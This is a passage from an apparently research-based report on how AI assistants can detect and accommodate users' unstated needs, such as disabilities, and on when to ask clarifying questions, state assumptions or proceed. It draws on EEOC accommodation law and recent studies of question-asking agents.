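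Wohn and colleagues then showed examples to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about them. One woman was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking somebody out. Another appreciated cautious advice because she didn't want to be pushed into something that would lead to burnout. An assistant therefore can't infer from a user's autism whether they want cautious advice.

Several participants suggested describing relevant traits or needs instead of saying "I am autistic". This lets the user decide which facts should affect the answer, but it doesn't make the advice neutral. Statements such as "I have poor social skills" changed the advice significantly in 64 of 72 combinations of model and stereotype, compared with 36 for disclosing autism, although the researchers had designed the scenarios to be sensitive to those statements. An assistant should not ignore a disclosure either, because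 people who mention their autism usually expect it to make some difference, as Wohn and colleagues point out.

The benchmark *AccessEval* (2025) compares answers to neutral queries with answers to queries that mention a disability. It found that some answers recommended tools for an unrelated disability.

### Alignment and the hiring study

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, found that alignment made models more biased against disabled candidates in hiring decisions. Alignment is the later training that adapts a model to human norms and preferences. They used American labor-market data to generate fictional candidates for 177 occupations. Each résumé stated the candidate's gender and race, and whether the candidate reported a disability. Each of 29 models then chose between two candidates at a time, for 70,800 pairs.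 Nine of the models had only been through the initial training on large amounts of text, and the other 20 had also been through alignment.

The aligned models selected disabled candidates about 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates. To isolate the effect of alignment, Wang and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with the same architecture, one aligned and one not. Alignment increased the penalty for disability by 152%, and it also increased the advantage that models gave to women and to Black candidates. The 152% figure is large partly because the original penalty was small. In absolute terms, alignment lowered a disabled candidate's odds of selection by about 5%. The penalty was much larger in earlier field experiments with human employers, where disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses.

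Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family they tested whose training data is fully open. They found that its safety alignment data had less material about how people treat or perceive the disabled than about the treatment of women or racial minorities. This may help explain the penalty, but they didn't test whether retraining a model on more balanced data would shrink it.

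The study applies only partly to AI assistants. The résumés stated the disability, so the models did not have to infer it. Job candidates also compete with each other, whereas an assistant can help one user without taking anything from another. And the study measured who got selected, not how well a model explains a lease to a disabled person. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that alignment makes a disability label harmless. Aligned models penalized disabled candidates more heavily when the résumé showed no work experience, which may matter more for assistants than the headline figure. If something similar happens in conversation, a label would most affect the answers given to users who say little else about themselves.

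### How people react to being profiled

Monteiro and colleagues' participants were mostly more curious than upset. They rated their comfort with 215 inferences about themselves at about 4 out of 5 on average, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Average comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but expected. Participants were also much less comfortable with advertisers using the inferences than with the platform doing so. They were frequent users who had agreed to give a research tool their chat histories, so they were probably more relaxed about such inferences than most people.

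An accurate inference can still make a user uncomfortable. This happened with fifteen of the inferences, often because they touched on something emotional or on an identity that could expose the person to discrimination. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) found only a weak correlation (0.263) between the accuracy of an inference and the user's comfort with it. Among participants who were less comfortable with an accurate inference, 65.3% said the information was sensitive or private.

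If a user repeats a question and the assistant offers shorter steps, she is unlikely to find this creepy, because she can see what prompted the offer. Mentioning her apparent ADHD first would be intrusive and surprising, even if she has it.

### What employers may assume and ask

In Mack Taylor's case, the Third Circuit stated the first half of the law's rule: "Employers cannot assume employees are disabled and need accommodations." The law even restricts what employers can ask job applicants. EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance* (1995) on questions before a job offer explains that employers used to ask about medical conditions on application forms and in interviews, and often excluded people based on their answers before considering whether they could do the job. A rejected applicant didn't necessarily know whether her disability was the reason.

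An employer therefore may not ask anything likely to reveal information about a disability before making a conditional offer. It can ask whether an applicant can do parts of the job, such as lifting a certain weight, and how she would do them. It can also ask how many days she missed at her last job, but not how many days she was sick. Asking about absences is allowed because people miss work for many reasons, including trouble with day care, and a question with many possible answers doesn't count as disability-related if only some of them would reveal a disability.

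Under the second half of the rule, an employer may tell applicants what the hiring process involves, such as a timed written test, and ask whether they will need an accommodation for it. It generally may not ask whether they will need one for the job itself, because usually only people with disabilities would say yes. The same objection applies to the question about the hiring process, but employers are presumably allowed to ask it because an applicant who needs a reader for a test has to say so beforehand. After a conditional offer, the EEOC lets an employer ask about needs on the job as long as it asks everyone entering the same job category.

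If a job applicant raises a need herself, the employer may ask limited questions about it. In one of the EEOC's examples, a woman applying to be a receptionist volunteers that she has diabetes and will need breaks to take medication. The employer may ask how often she will need breaks and how long they must be, but not about the diabetes. A good assistant would likewise ask only what it needs to know to make the adjustment.

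The reason for the ban applies only weakly to an assistant explaining a lease, since it has no job to withhold, but it applies fully if an operator uses the assistant to screen tenants or job applicants. In ordinary use, the permission to describe the process and ask everyone is more valuable. An assistant about to give twelve steps can tell any user how many there are and offer to go through them one at a time, without singling anyone out.

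### A thousand users

Simple arithmetic gives another reason to make offers to everyone. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, of whom 50 get lost in long instructions. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is a common one. A signal such as a repeated question appears in the conversations of 60% of those 50 users and 10% of the other 950. It flags 30 people who have the need and 95 who don't:

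30 / (30 + 95) = 24%

The signal has some value, since a flagged user is almost five times as likely as the average user to have the need. But if the assistant simplified its answers for all 125 flagged users, it would be wrong about three in four of them and would still miss 20 of the people who get lost. False alarms outnumber hits because the group without the need is much larger.

Requiring more evidence reduces false alarms but makes the assistant miss more people who have the need. If it waited for two independent signals of the same quality, it would flag about 28 people, be right about 18 of them (65%), and miss the other 32 of the 50 who have the need. In practice the signals probably wouldn't be independent, because someone who is double-checking a figure may well both repeat her question and correct the answer.

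Now suppose the assistant makes everyone a light offer, a single line mentioning that it can go one step at a time. This reaches all 50 people with the need, and the assistant doesn't have to guess who they are. Compared with making the offer only to flagged users, it reaches 20 more people who need it and 855 more who don't. This is worthwhile if the help benefits each of the 20 more than the line inconveniences about 43 other people combined. If the line takes two seconds to read, the help has to save each of the 20 roughly a minute and a half. That is easy to believe for a long set of instructions, provided that people who need the offer accept it. If only half of them do, the help has to save each person who accepts about three minutes.

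The general offer loses its advantage if the assistant repeats it in every message, because it adds to what users have to read and they start to skip it. It also works badly when there are many possible needs, since a line for each makes a long list. A user who is overwhelmed by text may never reach an offer at the bottom of a long answer. When the evidence of a need is strong, a general offer is needlessly indirect. If a user has said that she is reading on her phone between two meetings, the assistant should act on that. If she seems to have twice misunderstood a step that could hurt her, such as which wire to disconnect, the assistant should address the misunderstanding at once, even if it turns out that she had understood.

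### Users who stay silent

An assistant that never inferred unstated needs would avoid bad guesses, but it would also fail users who never speak up. These may include people in the greatest difficulty. The Third Circuit observed that an employee with a mental illness may find it hardest to explain her condition when her symptoms are flaring and she most needs help. A general offer of help reaches only users who recognize that it applies to them.

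The EEOC's guidance on performance and conduct gives the example of Odessa, who doesn't tell her employer about her learning disability, even when she starts having problems at work that she believes are connected with it. She discloses it and asks for an accommodation only after her supervisor notices the problems and talks to her about them. The employer can't refuse the accommodation merely because she waited. The supervisor only had to talk about her work, without guessing why it had suffered, and Odessa decided what else to reveal.

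A general question may achieve less than one about a particular difficulty, which gives the other person something specific to answer. Employers may always ask employees about their general well-being, according to the EEOC text reprinted in Corada's *Questions and Answers*, but Mack Taylor's supervisor tried much the same thing and learned very little.

An assistant can do for its users what Odessa's supervisor did for her. When it has grounds to raise a need the user hasn't stated, it should address the problem rather than its supposed cause. If the user has asked the same question about the lease in three different ways, it can try putting the total cost first and the conditions below it. The repeated questions aren't enough to infer that she has difficulty reading. If she does, she can choose whether to mention it, and the new answer may suit her either way.

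Some users will still show no sign of trouble and take up none of the assistant's offers. The assistant can help them only through its default answers.

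## Deciding whether to ask, state an assumption or proceed

When an assistant notices a gap in a request, or a sign that its answers aren't working, it can ask a clarifying question and wait for the reply, state an assumption by acting on its best guess and telling the user what it guessed, or act on the guess without mentioning it. Asking which of two dates a user means is a nuisance if the answer is the same for both, but it would be reckless to cancel her lease on an unstated guess.

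### What a question is worth

Asking, stating an assumption and proceeding can be compared using decision theory. The value of information is how much the expected result improves if the user answers a question before the assistant acts. The assistant should ask when that improvement outweighs the time and attention the question takes from the user.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write the value of a question as a difference between two expected results:

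value of a question = best expected result after the answer − best expected result without it

To work out the first term, the assistant picks the best response to each answer the user might give and averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. For the second term, it picks the one response that does best given what it already knows. If it would respond the same way whatever the user said, the two terms are equal and the question has no value, however much it would reveal about her. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that land at different times. Asking which airline the traveler prefers would tell the agent something about her, but only her arrival deadline would help it choose.

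The idea is much older than language models. In 1999 Eric Horvitz published principles for mixed-initiative systems, in which a person and a program can each take the lead. He wanted such systems to reason about their uncertainty over the user's goals, and to use dialogue to resolve the important uncertainties when that was worth the trouble. Around that time, researchers in preference elicitation, the study of how to find out what people want by questioning them, worked on the same problem. Some treated it as a sequence of decisions, because a question of little use in itself can lead to a more useful one. For example, an assistant might ask a tenant whether she has told her landlord that she is leaving. Her answer may not change the exit fee, but if she has told him, the date she did so might.

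### The lease in minutes

Suppose the user with the 30-page lease asks what it would cost to leave early. The fee depends on the month, which she hasn't named, and the assistant's best guess is the end of June. The figures that follow are invented. The guess has a 0.3 probability of being wrong, and a wrong guess wastes 10 minutes of her time because she starts planning around the wrong fee. Asking her takes 1 minute and removes 90% of the risk. The rest remains because she may misread the question or change her mind. A stated assumption ("this is for leaving on 30 June") takes her 0.1 minutes to read, and if it is wrong, she spots it early and loses only 2 minutes.

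The second column of numbers is for a reader who finds errors hard to spot, so she loses 8 minutes to a wrong assumption even though the assistant has stated it. In the last column, she has asked the assistant to send notice to her landlord. The assistant is much surer of the date, with an error probability of 0.05, but a mistake would be as bad for her as losing 500 minutes.

| Choice | Errors easy to spot | Errors hard to spot | Sending notice |
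|---|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.05 × 500 = 25 |
| Ask | 1 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.3 | 1.3 | 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.5 |
| State the assumption | 0.1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.7 | 0.1 + 0.3 × 8 = 2.5 | No help once sent |

For the first reader, stating the assumption is clearly better. Answering a question would take everyone like her a minute, including the 70% for whom the guess was right. Reading a stated assumption takes everyone six seconds, and those who have to correct it a little longer.

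Stating an assumption is the better choice only if the reader loses no more than 4 minutes, on average, when the assumption is wrong. A reader who catches an error loses 2 minutes and one who misses it loses 10, so she has to catch at least three errors in four. The 8 minutes in the second column correspond to catching one in four. The user in version A, who has struggled with walls of text since a concussion, could easily miss a line about 30 June in the middle of a long answer. Stated assumptions therefore work worst for some of the people who most need an adjustment, unless the assistant also makes the answer short enough for the line to stand out.

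The time it takes to answer a question also varies between users. A user who types slowly because of a tremor might need 3 minutes to reply instead of 1. Asking her would take 3.3 minutes in total, slightly longer than guessing silently, so the assistant should state its assumption if she can spot errors with any reliability.

The notice to the landlord is different because the user can't correct it after reading it. Asking her about the notice is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above about 1 in 450. The assistant could also write "I'll give notice for 30 June unless you'd like another date", but this protects her only if the assistant waits for her reply before sending anything, which makes the message a question with a suggested answer.

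### OpenAI's rule and the EEOC's

OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* has a similar rule without the arithmetic. When a user's intent is unclear, the model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. A robust answer would work whichever reading is right. For the lease, the assistant could give the fees for leaving in June, July and August in three lines, so it wouldn't need to guess or ask.

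OpenAI wants the model to be more cautious when it acts for a user than when it only answers her, and in particular to minimize the expected harm from mistakes that can't be undone. In one example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe her from newsletters and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI recommends that the assistant offer to show her the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. The assistant is just as likely to pick the wrong emails, but she can recover them if they are archived. In another example, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London through a saved account. The assistant lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a $4,000 limit, and waits for approval before spending anything.

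OpenAI also tells the model to avoid trivial questions by assuming that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. This is sensible for most details a user leaves out, but it is least accurate for users whose needs differ from the average, the people adjustments are meant to help. For example, a table of fees that suits an average reader may not suit someone listening through a screen reader.

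OpenAI has revised the document several times since then, including on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that revision organizes the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the revised text with an older one and found it "philosophically and practically similar", so OpenAI probably still wants its models to handle unclear requests in much the same way.

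The EEOC advises that there may be little or nothing to discuss when both the disability and the remedy are obvious. Asking is unlikely to improve a guess that is already very likely to be right. An assistant should likewise skip the question only when both the problem and the remedy are obvious. A user who writes "I can't read this table on my phone" has an obvious problem, but she might want a list, a narrower table or just the one figure she was looking for. Employers have an added reason to check that a remedy is obvious, since they may have to justify a mistake to a judge, whereas an assistant's confidence is rarely reviewed in this way.

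### What agents gain by asking

In *LHAW* (February 2026), Pu, Lee and colleagues measured how much asking questions helps agents, which are assistants that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision. They started with tasks that had complete instructions and that the agents could at least partly do, then removed one or two pieces of information, such as which file to use or the threshold for counting somebody as a top customer. They ran agents on each incomplete task several times to see whether the gap mattered. Some gaps made the agents fail every time, some made the results vary, and others did no harm because the agents could infer what was missing. The final set had 285 tasks from three benchmarks.

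They tested agents built on five models, with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user. On MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed every original task in at least one of three attempts. With information missing, it completed 47% of the tasks when it couldn't ask questions and 78% when it could, which recovered a little over half of the loss.

Pu and colleagues measured each model's efficiency by dividing its gain in percentage points by the total number of questions it asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas, but Sonnet gained 0.17 points per question and GPT-5.2 gained 0.07. On a benchmark of office tasks in a simulated software company, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest figure of all, 0.24 points per question, and asked questions in 18% of its attempts. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 87% of its attempts on that benchmark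 and gained 0.04 points per question.

A high gain per question is a doubtful goal, however. On the office tasks, GPT-5.2 improved by 6.5 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 4.8. An agent that asks only when the gap is obvious will have a high average gain even if it leaves many useful questions unasked. An agent deciding whether to ask another question needs to know how much that question would add.

Another of Pu and colleagues' experiments allows a rough estimate of that. They told Sonnet 4.5 different things about how busy the user was, then counted its questions over 300 attempts and measured the gain in checkpoint score, which gives credit for partly completed tasks. When told the user was a busy executive who shouldn't be disturbed over minor details, Sonnet asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. With no information about the user's time, it asked 186 and gained 23.3. When told the user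 was sitting beside it waiting to answer, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The first 62 extra questions therefore added about 0.11 points each, and the next 80 about 0.03 each. The differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them, but they suggest that Sonnet asked its more useful questions first. It also asked more often about gaps that caused failure than about harmless ones.

The simulated user in these experiments was ideal: it had the full original instructions, replied every time, and answered questions about the missing information while telling the agent to use its judgment on everything else. The instruction about the busy executive changed the agent's behavior, but Pu and colleagues did not assign a value to the user's time. Their results therefore give the benefit of asking, and anyone applying the value-of-information rule still has to estimate the burden on the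 user. A question may be well worth a minute of someone's time when an agent has been working for an hour, but that minute is a larger share of a short conversation about a lease.

### Training a model to ask better questions

Sonnet's order of questions came from its existing training, whereas Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, specifically to ask about the details that matter. They began with long, precise descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details of each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of the hidden details that its description contained.

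When the models could ask a patient simulated user one question for each hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the details and the untrained one 27.7%. When they couldn't ask anything, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%. Training had improved the model's questions but barely changed how well it guessed.

Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the model on 76 people. Each participant described a photograph and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15, before an image generator tried to reproduce the photograph. They did this three times with the trained model and three times with the untrained one. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The questions also brought the image closer to the photograph, and this improvement was nearly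 twice as large with the trained model on the researchers' similarity score (0.0160 against 0.0085).

The participants answered fewer questions but had more to read and write. A typical question from the trained model was about 21 words longer, and the answers were longer too, so counting questions would exaggerate how much effort the model saved them. For someone who has trouble reading or typing, three long questions might be worse than five short ones.

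The trained model was also poor at deciding when to stop asking questions. When it could choose for itself in the simulations, it usually asked too few, and it recovered fewer details than when it had to ask one question per detail. It had no practice in stopping, because in training it had always continued until it ran out of questions or the simulated user ran out of patience. Its reward also didn't subtract anything for the user's time. The experiment shows that a model can learn which question to ask, but it provides less evidence that a model can learn whether to ask at all.

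The method also assumes that the user knows exactly what she wants. Participants could look at their photograph throughout, and every hidden detail counted equally toward the reward. A user who doesn't know that an explanation could be written without metaphors has no such reference, and if asked what style she prefers, she may just say "whatever's easiest".

Huang and colleagues measure a question's value by how it changes the outcome of the task. They stop a simulated conversation and continue it in two ways, several times each, keeping the user's hidden goal the same. In one set of continuations, the assistant first asks the question. In the other, it carries on as it normally would, which can include asking questions later. The question's value is the difference between the two sets' average scores. For example, if trips met the user's needs in 70% of the continuations that began with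 the question and 60% of the others, the question would be worth 10 percentage points.

A second, lightweight model learns to predict this difference from the conversation alone. It then picks the question with the highest predicted value, and the assistant asks it if that value is above zero. A success that the assistant would have achieved anyway adds nothing to a question's value, and the value can be negative if the assistant tends to misuse the answer.

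With Qwen3-4B, another small model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings that Huang and colleagues tried. In travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method, and it correctly judged whether an instruction was missing something 84.0% of the time, against 77.5%. Some of its other leads were much smaller, such as 24.9% against 24.2% in telecom support, which is well within the variation between runs.

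CLEAT compares asking with what the assistant would normally do next, whereas the value-of-information formula assumes that the assistant always makes its best choice. CLEAT's comparison is more realistic for an assistant that sometimes chooses badly. But the method penalizes taking up the user's time only where a benchmark does, so in other cases a question that improves the result very slightly still counts as worth asking. Huang and colleagues used only simulated users, and their method depends on them because a developer can't take a real user through the same conversation ten times without her remembering the earlier runs.

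### Looking for the answer first

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) covers a possibility the other experiments leave out: the missing information may already be on file. It models one person who oversees several agents and is only sometimes available. An agent with a gap in its instructions can search existing records, ask the person, or work on the parts of the task that don't depend on the gap. Delays, searches, interruptions and answers all carry penalties, and the aim is to minimize the expected total.

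In one of their examples, there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of success. The chance that the next search succeeds falls to about 21% after one failure and about 4% after four, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't in the records. When the agent should ask depends on the penalty for interrupting the person. Each search carries a penalty of 0.1, and a period of delay and an answer from the person each carry a penalty of 1. If the penalty for the interruption itself is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits. If it is 3, the agent should ask after one failed search, and if it is 8, after three.

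They also found that an agent with other useful work can do better by asking sooner. An agent with nothing else to do wastes time while it waits for a reply, so it may as well search first. One that still has prices to add up can ask, then add them up while it waits. In a second example, a single unit of such work raises the probability that the person has to answer a question from 0.5 to 0.75 under the best policy, so asking more often doesn't necessarily make an agent worse.

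When several agents are waiting for a person to answer their questions, the best order depends on the whole set of tasks. Wang and colleagues describe an urgent task whose answer is probably on file and a less urgent one whose answer probably isn't. If these are the only two, it is better for the person to answer the urgent one first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, it is better to answer the less urgent one first and let the urgent agent search the files, because the search will probably leave the person free for the third task. The researchers tested a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, its cost was on average 18–31% lower than that of three standard rules.

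Most chat assistants have only one user and one task at a time, so order matters less for them, but they can still check the information they already have before asking. If a user wants help ending her lease, for example, the lease may allow tenants to leave only at the end of a quarter, or she may have mentioned three messages ago that her new job starts in July. If neither settles the move-out date, the assistant can explain the notice period and the deposit, which don't depend on it, and ask about the date in the same reply, so that she gets useful information even if she never answers.

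In their model, however, Wang and colleagues assume that the agents know the probabilities and costs, or have estimates of them, and that the person's answers are always correct. A chat assistant has to estimate these things from a few lines of text.

### When the model misjudges its own guess

In an ordinary conversation, the same model makes the guess and estimates that it has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the model has misinterpreted the user, its estimate of the risk is probably wrong too. Suppose the woman with the lease says "leave early" but means subletting the flat to a friend. A model that hasn't considered subletting gives it no probability. The value-of-information formula averages only over the answers the model has considered, so it assigns no value to the question that would have exposed the mistake.

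Some evidence suggests that models are overconfident in this way. Pu and colleagues compared ways of making an instruction incomplete, using Gemini 3 Flash, and found that vague wording could be harder for agents than leaving the detail out. A phrase such as "the file", which real users write all the time, often led agents to choose the wrong file confidently, whereas they could notice when the detail was missing entirely. Better estimates alone would not be enough, because the models in Su and Cardie's experiment often answered ambiguous questions without comment even though they recognized the ambiguity when asked about it.

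Rough estimates can still be useful. Huang and colleagues compared CLEAT with several methods, including a simpler rule called VoI-Gate, which scores the expected usefulness of asking and asks when the score passes a threshold tuned on separate data. VoI-Gate did better than the unaided model in eight of the ten settings, but in a guessing game called Telepathy it scored 39.0%, compared with 49.1% for the unaided model. CLEAT beat VoI-Gate in every setting, but its better estimates account for only part of the difference because it also trained the model on how to do the tasks.

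Estimates of a question's value also go out of date. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating these estimates while the model continued to learn, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings they tested. A question that helped an earlier version of the model might be unnecessary for a later one, or more useful because the later version makes better use of the answer. An operator that has worked out when its assistant should ask would therefore be wise to check again after switching models.

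The lease figures show when a bad estimate does harm. Suppose the assistant puts the chance that its guess about the date is wrong at 0.05, when the true figure is 0.3. For the reader who spots errors easily, it expects a silent guess to take 0.5 minutes, a question 1.05 and a stated assumption 0.2. It therefore states the assumption, which is still the best choice at 0.3. With her figures, stating the assumption beats asking at any error probability below 0.9, so the assistant hardly needs to know how reliable its guess is.

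The same overconfidence wastes time for the reader who finds errors hard to spot. The assistant expects a silent guess and a stated assumption to take 0.5 minutes each and a question to take 1.05, so it doesn't ask. She loses 2.5 or 3.0 minutes on average, when a question would have taken 1.3. If she has never mentioned the concussion, the assistant will probably also assume that she checks answers as easily as anyone else. It will then overestimate both the chance that its guess is right and the chance that she will notice if it's wrong.

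When an act is irreversible, the assistant can underestimate the chance of a mistake by more and still decide to ask, but this margin is too small to rely on. If it puts the chance of a wrong date on the notice at 0.01 instead of the true 0.05, it still asks. If it puts the chance at 0.001, it sends the letter without asking, and the true expected loss is 25 minutes. A model that has overlooked the right reading of the request could easily be that confident. For acts such as giving notice, paying money or permanently deleting files, the operator should require the user to confirm the important details however sure the model is, unless the user has already done so. The operator should keep the list of such acts short, since people who have to approve everything may stop reading what they approve.

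For less serious decisions, the assistant can use the user's behavior to correct its estimate. In version C, she has asked the same question three times, so the assistant's last two guesses about what she wanted have probably failed, and it has little reason to give the third the same 70% chance of success. If the chance of another miss is 0.6, a silent guess takes 6.0 minutes of her time on average, a question 1.6 and a stated assumption 1.3. The last two are close, and asking becomes better if another wrong answer would take more than 2.5 minutes of her time. She might give up after a third unhelpful answer, so the assistant should ask her what is missing.

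## What to ask and how to word it

The user who has asked the same question about her lease three times may not be able to say what is missing, even if the assistant asks her. If she knew what a better answer looked like, she would probably have asked for one. Employers also have to find out what an employee needs without prying, and the limits that the EEOC and the courts place on their questions are good rules for how an assistant should word its own. Those rules help less when a user can't put her need into words, and the form of the question matters more for her.

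### What an employer may ask

After an employee requests an accommodation, the EEOC lets her employer ask relevant questions to make an informed decision, including what type of accommodation she needs. She has to describe the problem the workplace barrier causes, so the most useful questions are about what she has trouble doing and what makes it hard.

If her disability or her need isn't obvious, the employer may also ask for documents, but only those that show she has a disability and needs an accommodation because of it. In most situations it can't ask for her complete medical records. If she has several disabilities, it can ask only about the one behind her request. The employer should specify what information it wants, and the EEOC advises it to explain why. It can also talk to her instead of asking for documents.

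Two of the EEOC's examples show when an employer can ask for more documentation. In one, an employee's doctor writes that she has diabetes, must test her blood sugar several times a day and may then need insulin, and asks for three or four ten-minute breaks a day. The employer can't ask for more, because the doctor has explained the condition, what it requires her to do at work and the change that would let her do it. In the other, an employee's doctor writes only that she has asthma and needs an air filter. The employer may ask for more, because the doctor hasn't explained how severe the asthma is or what problem at work makes the filter necessary.

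An assistant would need only the second of those missing facts. The severity of the asthma helps an employer decide whether the employee has a disability under the ADA, which an assistant never has to decide about a user. But the workplace problem determines whether the remedy will work. A filter might remove dust from a printer but do nothing about cold air from a loading door. Similarly, a user who asks for bullet points may want fewer words, or she may want to find her place again after looking away. Twenty long bullet points would help her find her place but wouldn't give her less to read.

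In Katherine Taylor's case, the Third Circuit warned that irrelevant medical details can embarrass an employee and feed prejudice. It gave the example that an employer can arrange a temporary transfer to a less demanding job for someone with bipolar disorder without knowing the intimate details of her marriage. Similarly, an assistant doesn't need to know when a user's migraines began, though it may need to know whether she finds a table harder to read than a paragraph.

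Even health services, which routinely work with diagnoses, can ask people about their needs instead. NHS England's *Accessible information standard requirements DAPB1605* describes how health and adult social care services should identify and record people's "information and communication support needs". An assistant can do the same by asking "Would it help to have this as audio?" instead of "Do you have a visual impairment?"

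### Giving a reason and not asking twice

Some evidence suggests that people find a question easier when they know what it is for. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people teach a simulated robot arm to carry a mug of coffee by repeatedly choosing the better of two movements. In two of the four conditions, participants first saw a message naming what the robot was unsure about, such as how far to stay from a laptop. In those conditions, they found the choices easier, understood their purpose better and reported a lower workload. The robot also learned the intended behavior more accurately.

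But one participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the feature the message named, and another preferred to balance all the features. An assistant should therefore explain why it is asking without telling the user what to care about. For example, it could ask, "The fee depends on the month, so which month are you leaving?"

Models sometimes ask users for information they have already given. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) tested five models as shopping assistants for simulated users. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2, since superseded, asked users to confirm preferences they had already stated clearly. When one user wanted a film with "a strong adult female lead", the model asked how strict that requirement was. That is like asking the employee with diabetes for a second note. The EEOC also applies the rule over time. If an employee proved a year ago that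 he has a permanent condition, his employer may ask why he needs a new accommodation but may not ask for fresh proof of the condition.

### Training a model to ask in order

A developer can put rules like these in an assistant's instructions, but researchers have also trained models to ask better questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) adapts an idea from diffusion models, which learn to produce images by removing noise that has been added to pictures. Instead of adding noise to pictures, the researchers deleted facts from profiles of people's tastes in films.

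The researchers began with a complete user profile. A large model, Gemini 2.0, sorted the facts in it from general to specific and wrote a question for each. In one example, the first question was about favorite genres and the last was about animated musical dramas. A program then worked backward from the last question, deleting each answer from the profile and saving the question with what was left, until the profile was empty. The researchers used these pairs to train a smaller model, Gemma 7B, to choose the next question from a partial profile. The trained model could then start with an empty profile and fill it in by asking questions.

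Montazeralghaem and colleagues let the model ask a simulated user up to ten questions and compared the rebuilt profile with the original. Training raised the overlap in wording, measured from 0 to 1, from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE and from 0.28 to 0.49 on BLEU. The trained model asked about genre and era early, and about humor and special effects late. It also did better when the profile recorded its earlier questions as well as the answers, which helped it avoid repeating questions.

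The simulated user looked up its answers in the finished profile and never got tired. A bigger problem for an assistant is that the model was designed to recover the whole profile, whereas an assistant should ask only what the decision needs. A film service may benefit from knowing everything about a customer's taste, but an assistant that tried to learn everything about a user's difficulties would in effect be asking for her complete medical records. It can still start with general questions, asking whether the length or the wording was the problem before it asks which words, and stop when it knows enough to act.

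### Which missing information matters

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied which questions are worth asking. They made incomplete versions of 500 real software problem reports by removing information, then gave a sample of 700 of these versions to a coding agent. The agent fixed 23.7% of the problems, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports.

To find out which information mattered most, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Suppose an agent fixes 20% of bugs with a bare report, 35% if the report includes the error message, 25% if it includes the expected behavior, and 44% with both. (These figures are invented.) The error message adds 15 points if it comes first and 19 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average:

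(15 + 19) / 2 = 17

The expected behavior adds 5 or 9 points, depending on the order in which the information is added, so its value is the average, 7. The two values add up to the full gain of 24 points. With more than two kinds of information, the average covers every possible order.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues calculated these values from a statistical model of the agent's successes and failures. Information about the error had 34% of the total weight, followed by details of how to make the fix (18%) and the software version (16%). The margins of error overlapped, so this ranking is only a rough guide. Version details were missing from only 3% of the very incomplete reports they had studied, which suggests that a detail can matter a lot even if it is rarely missing.

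They also studied whether users could answer the questions, counting a question as answerable if its answer was in the full report but not in the incomplete one. Answerable questions tended to be about things users could see, copy or try for themselves, such as which version of Python they had. Unanswerable ones were about judgments or inner workings, such as which version would be best. A reader could probably answer "Where did you stop reading?" but not "What reading level suits you?"

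They then trained a small model, CLARITI, and rewarded it for questions that were specific to the problem, not already answered in the report, answerable by users and high in Shapley weight. On 250 incomplete reports, the coding agent succeeded 36.8% of the time after CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions, and 35.6% of the time after GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1. The difference in success is only three reports, so CLARITI's real advantage is that it asked fewer questions. The agent succeeded 22.4% of the time with no questions and 41.6% with the full reports.

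Only about 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable by the researchers' own test, nearly the same as for GPT-5. The others asked for something that was already in the incomplete report or missing from the full one. The test may be too strict, because people often know more than they write in a report, but the user was simulated here too. An assistant should make it easy for users to reply "I don't know" and still be able to help those who do.

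There is less evidence from real people, but it supports the same conclusion. In *Curiosity by Design* (2025), users compared a trained coding assistant's questions with a baseline's and preferred the trained assistant's for precision and focus in 68% of cases.

### Words with several meanings

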